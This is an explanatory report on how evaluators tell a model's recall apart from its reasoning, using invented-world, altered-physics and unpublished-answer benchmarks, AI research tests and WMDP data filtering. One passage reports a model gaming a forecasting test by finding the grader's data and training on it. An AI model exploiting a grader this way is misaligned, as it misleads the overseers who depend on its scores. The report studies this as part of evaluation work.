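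One counterfactual test replaced a familiar rule of mathematics with an invented one, which was stated in the question. For instance, if addition comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20, not 14. The larger of the two models fell from 74.8% accuracy on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones, and the smaller fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one example, a model ignored the new order of operations and applied the usual one.

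Three doctoral students examined 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. Faulty questions therefore explain only a small part of the fall. Working against a well-practised rule is probably harder in itself, for people as well as models, and this may explain some of the rest. But a model that applies the usual rule after reading the new one has fallen back on what it learned in training. Ordinary unseen problems would not have revealed that habit, because the usual rule gives the right answers to them.

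## Tests set in invented worlds

Changing one rule leaves the rest of a question familiar, so some researchers set a whole test in an invented world. Because its people, places or physical laws are made up, a model cannot answer by recalling facts about particular real things. A model may still fail such a test simply because the problem is hard, so the most informative designs include a matching version about the real world.

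### Two worlds with the same structure

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) builds a matching pair of worlds from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between things. For example, one link records that the actor Ryan Reynolds was born in Vancouver, and another that Vancouver is named after George Vancouver.

First, a program sampled a set of related facts. It started from subjects on Wikipedia's list of popular pages, followed links outward for 11 rounds, and kept a densely connected core.

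Next, a language model replaced every proper name. A city's new name had to sound like a city's, and related names had to stay related. Vancouver became Metronis, so George Vancouver became Altheon Metronis. The new names also could not hint at the originals, since a name like Torioka for Tokyo would still suggest Japan. Every date moved by 39 years, which hid the real year but kept the order of events and the time between them. Common nouns such as "dog" and "oxygen" stayed the same.

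A model then wrote a document about each thing in the invented world before converting it into the real-world version. The order matters because a model writing about Austria might add facts about Vienna from its training data. Its training data contains nothing about Austria's invented counterpart, so it has to keep to the facts supplied. Each world has 6,290 documents, and only the names and dates differ between worlds. Two researchers checked 798 facts against the documents and found no contradictions. Construction cost about $372 in model fees, so evaluators could cheaply generate new worlds if this one leaked.

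Finally, the team wrote 1,200 matched pairs of questions. Each question requires two to four facts from different documents. In one pair, the real-world question is about the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. In the invented version, the actor is Derek Veylan and the answer is Altheon Metronis. The team also wrote 1,000 matched pairs of navigation tasks, in which a model has to get from one page to another by clicking links in at most 30 steps.

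### The knowledge advantage gap

The knowledge advantage gap is a model's score on the real version minus its score on the invented one:

KA = *P*(real) − *P*(synthetic)

For the questions, *P* is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the model's answer overlaps in wording with the correct one. Without documents, GPT-5-mini scored 21.6 on the real questions and 0.2 on the invented ones, so KA = 21.6 − 0.2 = 21.4. For navigation, *P* is the percentage of tasks where the model reached the target page.

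Gu and colleagues tested four models on both tasks and two others on navigation alone. The table gives the gap in each condition.

| Model | Questions: no documents | Questions: one search | Questions: repeated search | Questions: documents supplied | Navigation: links only | Navigation: links and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.4 | 25.4 | 16.2 | −2.0 | 31.0 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.8 | 20.1 | 8.5 | −4.9 | 20.5 | 13.5 |
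| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 | 20.8 | 12.3 | −10.3 | 15.4 | 9.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.8 | 21.5 | 14.7 | −9.2 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | – | – | – | – | 27.9 | 17.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | – | – | – | – | 27.4 | 16.9 |

Without documents, nobody could know where Derek Veylan was born. All four models scored below 2 on the invented questions, which confirms that the new names did not reveal the answers. The gap between the real-world and invented scores in this condition therefore measures how much stored facts help a model that has no other information. It does not divide the real-world score into recall and reasoning, because a model that names George Vancouver from memory may have had to retrieve two facts and connect them.

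In the second condition, a search system used the question to fetch documents once before the model answered. GPT-5-mini's scores rose to 49.8 on the real questions and 24.4 on the invented ones, so the gap widened. The search found more of the needed documents for the real questions, with 56% in the top five results, compared with 45% for the invented ones. The question about Ryan Reynolds never mentions Vancouver, but a search system built on language models may associate the two. A model can also fill in a missing fact from memory, but only when the question is about the real world.

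Repeated search lets a model reason between searches, so it can learn that Veylan was born in Metronis and then look up Metronis. This raised GPT-5-mini's score to 38.1 on the invented questions and 54.3 on the real ones, which narrowed the gap to 16.2 points. The gap can also narrow because a model does worse on the real questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it shrank mainly because the real-world score fell from 43.5 to 38.3, and Gu and colleagues think the gpt-oss models had trouble following the required format.

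In the last condition for questions, the model received ten documents, including all the ones it needed, so it didn't have to search. Every model did better in the invented world than in the real one. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts distract models from the text they are given. The scoring may also have contributed, since a real place can have several correct names, while an invented one has only the name in the documents. The models could combine unfamiliar facts once they had them, and most of the performance they lost in the invented world came from failing to find those facts.

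In navigation, letting models see each page's text as well as its links narrowed the gap by 6 to 11 points but never closed it. One reason is that models can use outside knowledge to find shortcuts through the real pages. A model heading for the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that the page on Ghent would probably help because Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. With links only, GPT-5-mini drew on such knowledge in 48% of its steps on the real pages. Using a recalled fact to choose a route is planning, so the gap includes reasoning that stored facts make possible.

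### Familiar text without recited answers

A later study of nine models, including the two gpt-oss ones, found a different pattern when the models were given the documents. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) prepared 12 questions about the opening section of each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They then made ten fictitious versions of every passage by replacing its names, numbers and dates, following rules that kept totals correct and lifespans realistic.

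All nine models scored lower on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate rose by more than three-quarters, from 4.3% to 7.7%. The losses were larger, between 6.5 and 8.1 points, on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details.

Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers on reasoning questions matched the real-world answers. Such matches should have been common if the models had been recalling what they had learned about the real topic. The models mostly used the passage they were given, but used it slightly less well when its contents were unfamiliar. Accuracy fell further when about half of the details were real and half invented, presumably because the passage then contradicted what the models had learned about the real people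 and places it still named.

The two studies may disagree because they created their real-world versions differently. A model wrote the *SynthWorlds* documents from scratch for both worlds, whereas the real passages in *MemoReason* came from Wikipedia, and the tested models had probably trained on them many times. New numbers could also have made the arithmetic harder, as they did in GSM-Symbolic, but this cannot be the main explanation, because eight of the nine models' scores fell most on questions that did not depend mainly on arithmetic or dates.

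A knowledge advantage gap, in which a model scores lower in an invented world than in the real one, does not prove that the model was recalling answers to the real-world questions. A familiar setting can make reasoning easier even if the model has no stored answer.

### Societies generated from scratch

A program can also generate a world without copying the structure of the real one. *PhantomWiki* (2025) presents a program that invents characters, gives them family trees, friendships and personal facts, and writes an encyclopedia-style entry about each. The program also generates questions and their answers. During the test, the model has access only to the entries.

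The questions follow chains of relationships. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), which uses the same generator to train models that search for information, gives the example of "the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice". Its chains can have up to seven links. An evaluator can make the test harder by adding characters or links while keeping the style of the articles and the kinds of relationship the same. This shows, for instance, how performance changes with chain length. However, the scores do not yield a knowledge advantage gap, because there is no real society to compare the invented one with.

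Training experiments offer some evidence that invented worlds exercise a useful skill. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on generated material, including PhantomWiki's societies, improved on five sets of real-world questions, one of which was the real half of *SynthWorlds*. Invented societies contain no facts that would help with those questions, so the paper attributes the improvement to the models getting better at combining facts.

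The same result creates a problem for testing. Once developers train a model on generated societies, a newly generated one is unfamiliar only in its details, because the model has practised on many others of the same type. Nwadike and colleagues call this task contamination.

### Altered laws of physics

Other researchers keep the real world's objects and change its laws. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the operators or exponents in 12 established physical laws to make 108 altered ones. It also adjusts the units of each law's physical constant to keep the equation consistent. A model has to discover the altered law by choosing experiments and examining the results.

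Suppose a model is investigating gravity. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter. If the hidden law uses the cube of the distance instead of the square, the force drops to an eighth. Reciting Newton's law will then give the wrong answer, but a model can find the right exponent by reasoning from its measurements. The test counts a formula as correct if it has the right mathematical form, whatever value the model gives the constant.

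Each law appears alone, within a simple system and within a complex one, making 324 tasks. In the systems, the model cannot measure the hidden law's output directly and has to work back to it using other laws, which it is given. GPT-5 found 75.9% of the laws overall. It found 90.3% of the least altered laws when they appeared alone, but only 40.3% of the most altered ones in complex systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 65.4% overall and 16.7% in that last group. Three models without reasoning training each found less than 10% overall.

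The altered laws rule out simple recitation, but the drop in scores from easy to hard tasks doesn't measure recall because, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, more heavily altered laws are both less familiar and more complicated. Matching scores for the original laws would help separate the two effects, but their main results don't include them.

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that *NewtonBench* gives the model too much help, because the altered laws keep their familiar form and the model is given the relevant variables. This criticism is slightly unfair, since some alterations replace operators. The *DiscoverPhysics* benchmark has 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that change over time. The model releases test particles, observes their paths with some measurement error, and submits an explanation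 and a program that predicts motion. To pass, it needs accurate predictions and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 from an AI judge that follows an expert's marking guide.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt and 50% with five. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%. GPT-5.4 had passed only 4.5% with five attempts, so performance was improving quickly. Wiemann and colleagues used default reasoning settings and regard the scores as lower bounds. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of the 11 models, but Opus 4.7 gave slightly better explanations. A model can fit a formula to its data without identifying what causes the motion, and a test that scored only predictions would not detect this.

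Two other designs control what the model knows in different ways. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) varies how much prior information the model receives about a physics problem, which shows how far the model depends on that information. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a simulated room with several scenes that each change one physical law, and a control scene with ordinary physics. The control can reveal whether a model reports strange laws where there are none.

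### The effect of the supporting software

A low score in an altered world may also reflect how the model organises its investigation. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly small recent models software that records their hypotheses and the evidence for and against each, and prompts them to check their conclusions against this record before submitting them. They kept the number of experiments allowed the same.

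On *NewtonBench*, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.7% with a basic setup and 53.0% with the new software. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score rose from 46.6% to 60.9%, and Muse-Glimmer-30B's from 66.5% to 72.1%. On *DiscoverPhysics*, the share of worlds that Gemini 3.7 Flash passed within three attempts rose from 18.2% to 36.4%. These percentages match two and four worlds out of 11, so this test probably used only the 11 public worlds.

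Yu and colleagues also examined why Flash-Lite went wrong on *NewtonBench*. In 25.1% of its attempts with the basic setup, it made claims that its own data did not support. In 15.7%, it noticed conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis. The new software reduced these rates to 19.8% and 9.5%, so at least some of the original failures came from poor record-keeping and checking.

### What invention leaves in place

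Invented worlds remove less knowledge than they seem to. Gu and colleagues deliberately preserve general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals employ doctors or that a parent's parent is a grandparent, because the documents would make no sense without it. The gap in *SynthWorlds* therefore measures how much it helps to know facts about particular named things. Much of a scientist's knowledge is general, including how a class of materials behaves or why a type of experiment fails, and renaming people, places and institutions would leave that knowledge intact.

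The altered physics benchmarks keep models from relying on some of their general knowledge, but not all of it. One world in *DiscoverPhysics* has a force that fades unusually fast with distance, known as a Yukawa force. A model with Yukawa forces in its training data can recall the right kind of law. Wiemann and colleagues call their worlds curated rather than truly novel.

Renaming also leaves the pattern of relationships unchanged, and a distinctive pattern can identify its subject. Einstein under a false name, for example, would be much easier to recognise if the document still said that einsteinium was named after him. Gu and colleagues removed pages with this kind of leak. They also told GPT-5-mini that each document described something real under a false name, asked it to guess what, and discarded every page it guessed correctly. This is a demanding check, but a stronger model might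 recognise more, especially by combining several pages. The near-zero scores without documents do not rule this out, because the model then saw only the questions, which contain far fewer clues.

If a test has no real-world version, the cause of a failure is unclear. Suppose a model cannot answer a question about a friend's parent's sister in a generated society. The chain of relationships may be too long for the model, or the model may rely on background knowledge that the invented setting removes. A matched real-world version helps distinguish these explanations. Failing both versions suggests that the task itself is too hard, while passing only the real-world one shows that familiarity helped.

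The gap between a model's scores in the real and fictitious settings should be reported with both scores, since a small gap can mean that the model does equally well in both or equally badly. In *MemoReason*, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.4 points in the fictitious setting, less than half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it was still the weaker reasoner, scoring 76.9% on the fictitious questions against Sonnet's 92.3%.

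### From invented worlds to dangerous capabilities

All of these tests assess general reasoning rather than dangerous capabilities, and their subjects are mostly encyclopedia facts, family ties and physics. Zheng and colleagues expect results from *NewtonBench* to carry over to chemistry and biology, because discovery in all these fields involves isolating variables and working out how they relate. Results from Yu and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They also tested whether models could discover how the speed of an enzyme reaction depends on conditions such as temperature and acidity. With the basic setup, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.7% and Flash-Lite 64.2%, although Flash-Lite had done better on *NewtonBench*. If the ranking of two models can reverse between physics and enzyme chemistry, a score in invented physics is weak evidence of ability in laboratory biology.

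A more basic objection to removing knowledge is that real experts use what they know. A chemist facing an unfamiliar reaction thinks of similar ones, and a malicious user would have access to all of a model's knowledge as well as its reasoning. An attacker would not need a model that reasons well about a world with different facts. In test theory terms, a test set in an invented world can under-represent the construct, here expert skill, because drawing on relevant knowledge is part of that skill.

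The objection is strongest for known weapons (CB-1), because a test that makes recall useless would leave out much of the risk. A test set in an invented world is better suited to novel weapons (CB-2), but background knowledge about the real world would still help in developing them.

Success and failure in an invented world therefore deserve different weight. A model that succeeds has shown that it can work with unfamiliar facts or laws, which is a reason not to dismiss its other results as memorization. A model that fails may do much better on a real problem, where its knowledge applies. Assessors can partly avoid this problem by using real but unpublished material, so that the model cannot recall the answer but can still use its other knowledge.

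## Questions whose answers were never published

Questions with unpublished answers can come from events after the training cutoff, results that researchers have kept private, and unsolved problems. These sources differ in how long the answer stays out of a model's training data and in how much related material is public.

### Where unpublished answers come from

A model cannot have stored the result of a football match played after its training cutoff. It may still be right by naming the favourite, so an assessor needs to know how often such a guess would be right. Scientific results are harder to date because researchers often post a preprint or give a talk months before a journal publishes their paper. A paper that came out after the cutoff may therefore describe a result that was public before it. An assessor also can't rely on the same cutoff for the next model, which will have a later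 one, or on any cutoff for a model that can search the web.

Private results avoid the problem of dates, but using them in a test can expose them. To test a closed model, an assessor usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and a developer that kept them could work out the answers and train on both. Closely related results may also be public. If a laboratory has published the melting points of nine similar compounds and held back the tenth, a model can estimate the tenth from the pattern. While the test stays secret, outsiders cannot check whether its questions and marking are sound.

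An unsolved problem has no answer for a model to recall, unless someone solved it in an overlooked paper. Assessors can use such problems only if they can check a solution without already having one. Partial results and useful techniques are usually public, so a model may still recall much of what it needs.

### Unpublished calculations in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Some came from the specialists' research notes, but more often a contributor altered a problem from one of their own recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem takes a published calculation about a five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the equivalent in four dimensions. The solver has to know or find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, which took one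 of the paper's authors about a day. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that they can be solved by extending an existing result with known techniques.

They turned every answer into numbers that a program could mark, and ran five agents (models with software tools) once with web search and once without. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with search, at an average of $2.33 each, and 46 without. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. The other three solved between 21 and 34. As recently as February 2025, the models tested on *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), a set of 57 new problems, failed most of the research-level ones.

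Recall of the answers explains little of Astra's score. Astra initially seemed to get several more problems wrong, but the contributors found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. A model reproducing a leaked answer key would have repeated those mistakes. The answers to other problems may still have leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve them.

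Recall of the literature explains much more. Many problems depend on detailed formulas from papers, and one uses notation that a person could not understand without looking up the original paper. Agents without web access solved nearly as many problems as agents with it, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. Known methods can also mislead. Even with web access, two weaker agents, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, applied the published five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional problem without making the necessary changes.

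*TheoPhysEval* is therefore good evidence that leading models can adapt expert methods to new cases, which takes reasoning as well as a great deal of recall. It is weaker evidence that they can work without an expert. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists also have to choose a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing questions and at switching to more tractable ones. The team suggests this may be why agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the new model had solved two open problems in black hole physics.

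The benchmark will be less useful for future models because the problems are now online, and a solution to one of them came out soon after the experiments.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The answer to a theoretical calculation follows from the equations and the details in the question, but the outcome of a laboratory experiment may depend on facts that nobody has measured. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can predict such outcomes in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Each task describes a set of experiments that differ in some detail, such as the solvent, and the agent has up to eight hours to rank them by a measured result, such as the yield. The agent can search the web, write programs and run simulations.

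The score is a rank correlation. For *n* experiments without ties,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an experiment's predicted rank and its measured rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. Suppose an agent ranks five experiments but reverses the order of the first three and swaps the last two. The differences are 2, 0, −2, 1 and −1, their squares add up to 10, and the score is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

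The best of the 13 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, did slightly worse than that. It averaged 0.478 on the 100 public tasks, after adjustment for the ones it did not complete. It refused 56 tasks, including every medicine task, because of a safety filter for biological risk. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431. The lowest average was 0.227.

These 100 tasks come from papers published between January 2025 and August 2026, so recall could have helped. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models tested, has a training cutoff of June 2026. Tu and colleagues removed identifying details, forbade agents from using the source study, and required them to disclose any results they remembered. Agents disclosed a recollection in 42% of their reports, but those runs did not score detectably higher.

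Another 16 tasks use unpublished experiments on antibody variants, reaction conditions and battery electrolytes. The 11 agents that completed at least nine of these averaged between 0.21 and 0.41. Twelve of the 13 agents did significantly better than random, so most had some predictive ability that did not depend on memorized results. That ability varied greatly with the property being predicted. Every agent scored at least 0.89 when ranking electrolytes by conductivity, but none scored above 0.07 when ranking them by the range of voltages they withstand, and one scored −0.55.

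On the public tasks, the agents' rankings correlated more strongly with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Measurement error could explain part of this difference, because it lowers the agents' correlation with the measurements but not with one another. But the agents also tended to assume simple trends. When experiments differed in a quantity such as temperature or concentration, a quarter of the agents' rankings followed that quantity almost perfectly, compared with 11% of the real orders. Tu and colleagues had deliberately avoided experiments with simple trends, so assuming such trends may work better on other experiments. Still, an assessor should not treat agreement among several models as independent confirmation of a prediction.

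Astra scored no higher at its highest effort setting than at medium effort, though it typically took almost five times as long. Tu and colleagues found that unsuccessful agents often calculated something tractable that had little influence on the outcome. Scores on the public tasks may understate the agents' general ability, because the team chose many of these tasks partly for their difficulty, which it judged mainly from Astra's results in trial runs. But the team did not use model scores to choose the private tasks, and the agents did no better on those.

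### Correct results and sound reasoning

An agent can also get the right result for a bad reason. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues looked for this in more than 25,000 runs across eight types of scientific task (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, 2026). Some tasks were mainly procedural, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions in a simulated solution. The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, each with two common kinds of supporting software. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

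For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the agent's written steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and marked which steps depended on which. On 25 runs that people also labelled, it agreed with them 95.7% of the time. Agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the sampled runs, and proposed untested hypotheses in 53%. They revised a belief because evidence contradicted it in only 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%.

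Suppose an agent has to identify an ion and guesses a common one. A test contradicts the guess, but the agent misinterprets the result and so ignores it. If the sample does contain the common ion, the agent gets full marks. It may have relied on a stored association between such questions and that ion, and it will probably fail when the sample contains a rarer one. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that a correct answer reached this way doesn't indicate how reliable the agent would be on new problems. On the tasks that required hypotheses, an agent's chance of succeeding four times in a row fell below 10%.

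The study's title overstates its results. Agents ignored evidence most often on procedural tasks (82% of runs), where they were also most successful. Much of a routine procedure's output may need no response, so ignoring it is not always a fault. A model's written steps are also an incomplete record of how it reaches an answer.

Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that better supporting software alone cannot fix these problems, because the choice of software accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. But neither kind of software they compared was designed to track hypotheses. Yu and colleagues added software that was, and it improved newer models' results on *NewtonBench*.

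### Tests of AI research ability

AI companies have many unpublished results in their own field. They test models on AI research because a model that could do it well might greatly speed up the development of more capable ones.

In external testing before the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an early version of the model attempted an unpublished machine-learning task. The aim was to rediscover five key insights that the task's creators had reached. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found four and Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Nobody had measured how long people took on the full task. From people's results on a simpler version, the testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find and test the four insights.

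The model could not have read the creators' own account of the insights, although other researchers may have published similar ideas. The testers also saw faults like those Ríos-García and colleagues had found in older models. Mythos Preview tested its hypotheses too little, judged the quality of its ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. It had little time for experiments, so the result is a lower bound. But the task may have been unusually suitable for AI because it was well defined and gave fast, clear feedback.

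In another Anthropic test, on forecasting, the same model found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic excluded such runs from the scores. Keeping an answer off the internet is therefore not enough if the agent can find it on the computer it is using.

Anthropic's staff also claimed several times early on that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. On closer examination, each contribution was real but smaller than it had first appeared, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. A new result is evidence of a model's originality only if the record shows who supplied the idea.

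Anthropic has also built a benchmark called CoBench from historical snapshots of its own work. A snapshot can leave out what the staff did next, so a model has to work with what they knew at the time. Outsiders' publications are unlikely to contain the solution, but Anthropic's later code and discussions might. The benchmark therefore guards against recall only if Anthropic keeps that material out of the model's training data and inaccessible to the model during the test.

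METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses several research tasks of its own. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report; a test of conceptual reasoning; and Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Many techniques from the contest are public, so a model can recall them, but it still has to find out which ones work under the new restrictions.

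In November 2026, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on the speed task and on information from Anthropic. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

Such judgements rely increasingly on evidence other than test scores. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. But on an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. By November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described these capabilities as fast-growing and harder to measure.

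Evidence from inside a company can partly fill the gap, but outsiders may not be able to see it. METR had extensive access to internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust.

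### Proofs of open problems

Open mathematical problems avoid much of this secrecy, because anyone with the proof can check it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can verify step by step. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems that are too hard to solve exactly, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction.

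In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, signed by its model Claude. A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors, such as a rotation or a stretch. In finite-dimensional spaces over the complex numbers, with at least two dimensions, every such operator maps some line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where a larger closed subspace may take the place of the line. The paper constructs an operator that has no such subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer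 proof checkers.

A model could have guessed whether the answer to the second problem was yes or no, but it could not have recalled either proof, because none existed. Chandra and colleagues list other open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow. These results refute the claim that language models can only retrieve or lightly rearrange what they have read. If Moshkovitz is right, the Unique Games proof used a new method to reach a new result, which is much stronger evidence of originality than success on problems that can be solved by routinely applying known methods.

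Proofs also avoid the main worry raised by Ríos-García and colleagues. An agent that correctly identifies an ion may have been lucky, but a valid proof contains the reasons why its conclusion is true, even if the model searched carelessly and made many mistakes before finding it.

However, a celebrated proof does not show how often a model succeeds. Companies have more reason to announce solutions than failed attempts, and a model may have failed on many other problems before solving a famous one. People may also have chosen problems that seemed within reach. The proofs also do not show that a model can succeed without recalling known theorems and techniques.

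### Where checking is slow or costly

Fast checking helps produce these successes as well as confirm them. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, and a proof checker can pick out the valid one. If a laboratory has time to test only five attempts at an equally difficult problem, the chance is about 0.5%. The model would therefore seem far more capable in mathematics than in laboratory work, even though its chance of success per attempt is the same in both.

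Achievements in mathematics should therefore carry over best to fields where wrong ideas can be ruled out quickly and easily. Finding new software flaws is one such field, because a tester can often check a suspected flaw by running the program. Laboratory biology is much less like mathematics. Experiments can take weeks, and a failure may have several possible causes, so researchers have to judge in advance which ideas are worth testing.

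Current models seem weak at that judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card, which describes Mythos 5.2 as "overestimating the degree of novelty afforded by minor variations to existing work" in a biology exercise. The agents in *Science Prediction Universe* also overestimated the scores they would get, by 0.20 on average, and their estimates bore almost no relation to their actual scores.

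A model with poor judgement can still be useful in slow fields. In a typical run of *Science Prediction Universe*, the agent put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% for random rankings. A team that can test only a few of many candidates would gain something from such a ranking. The team could also give the model each result as it came in, whereas the agents in the benchmark had to commit to their answers before seeing any results.

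For Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, the relevant comparison is with a rare specialist, who also has to work with slow and ambiguous feedback. A correlation of 0.43 might be close to what such a specialist could achieve on the same experiments or well below it, and an assessor would need specialists' predictions for those experiments to know which. Refusals add to the uncertainty, because the strongest models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, completed few of the biology tasks and none of the medicine ones.

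## Removing knowledge from a model and looking inside it

Altered, invented and unpublished questions all change the test. Researchers can also keep the usual test and change the model, by training it without certain material. If the model's score falls sharply, the ability depended on that material. Other researchers look inside a trained model, because recall and reasoning might leave different traces there even when they produce the same answer.

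### A knowledge test with shortcuts

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Subject experts wrote its biology part, WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 four-option questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but closely related to biological threats. A high score shows that a model knows such facts, but doesn't show that it could make a biological weapon.

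In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that many of the questions do not require the knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the team showed three open models the options without the questions, the models picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time. All three got the same 405 questions right. The team labelled these shortcut questions and the other 868 robust questions.

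The label is slightly misleading, because a model can choose the right option without seeing the question and still be using knowledge rather than a trick such as choosing the longest option. If only one of four options is a true statement, a model that knows some biology can recognise it.

### Training without the material

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model would lack hazardous knowledge if the relevant text was left out of its training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

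Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model picked out of research papers on WMDP-Bio's topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. The rest, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training, go to a small classifier that the team trained to recognize text on those topics. In a trial, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

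The strong version of the filter removes every flagged document without using the classifier. The weak version does the same for most of the training, but in the final phase, which contains much more scientific text, it keeps flagged documents that the classifier labels harmless. The table gives the models' percentage scores on WMDP-Bio.

| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
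|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

These scores include lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it scores

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

A score of 43.2% then corresponds to knowing 24% of the answers, and 34.7% to knowing 13%. On the robust questions, the strong filter therefore removed about half of what the model seemed to know.

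The other half may not be knowledge either. On 1,076 suitable questions, the team measured the probability each model gave to each answer separately, so that it could not compare the options. The unfiltered model then scored 36%, and the filtered models fell to about chance. Most of the filtered models' remaining success on the robust questions probably came from comparing options.

The strong filter lowered scores on the shortcut questions by 24 percentage points, compared with 9 points on the robust questions. If the shortcut questions tested only tricks, removing biology texts should have made little difference. The unfiltered model must have been using some biological knowledge, or at least familiarity with how biologists write, to choose among the options.

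Familiarity with biology text may raise a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge even if the model learns no correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to contain false information. They expected this to lower the scores further, but it often raised them. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the answer options.

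### Whether the knowledge was really gone

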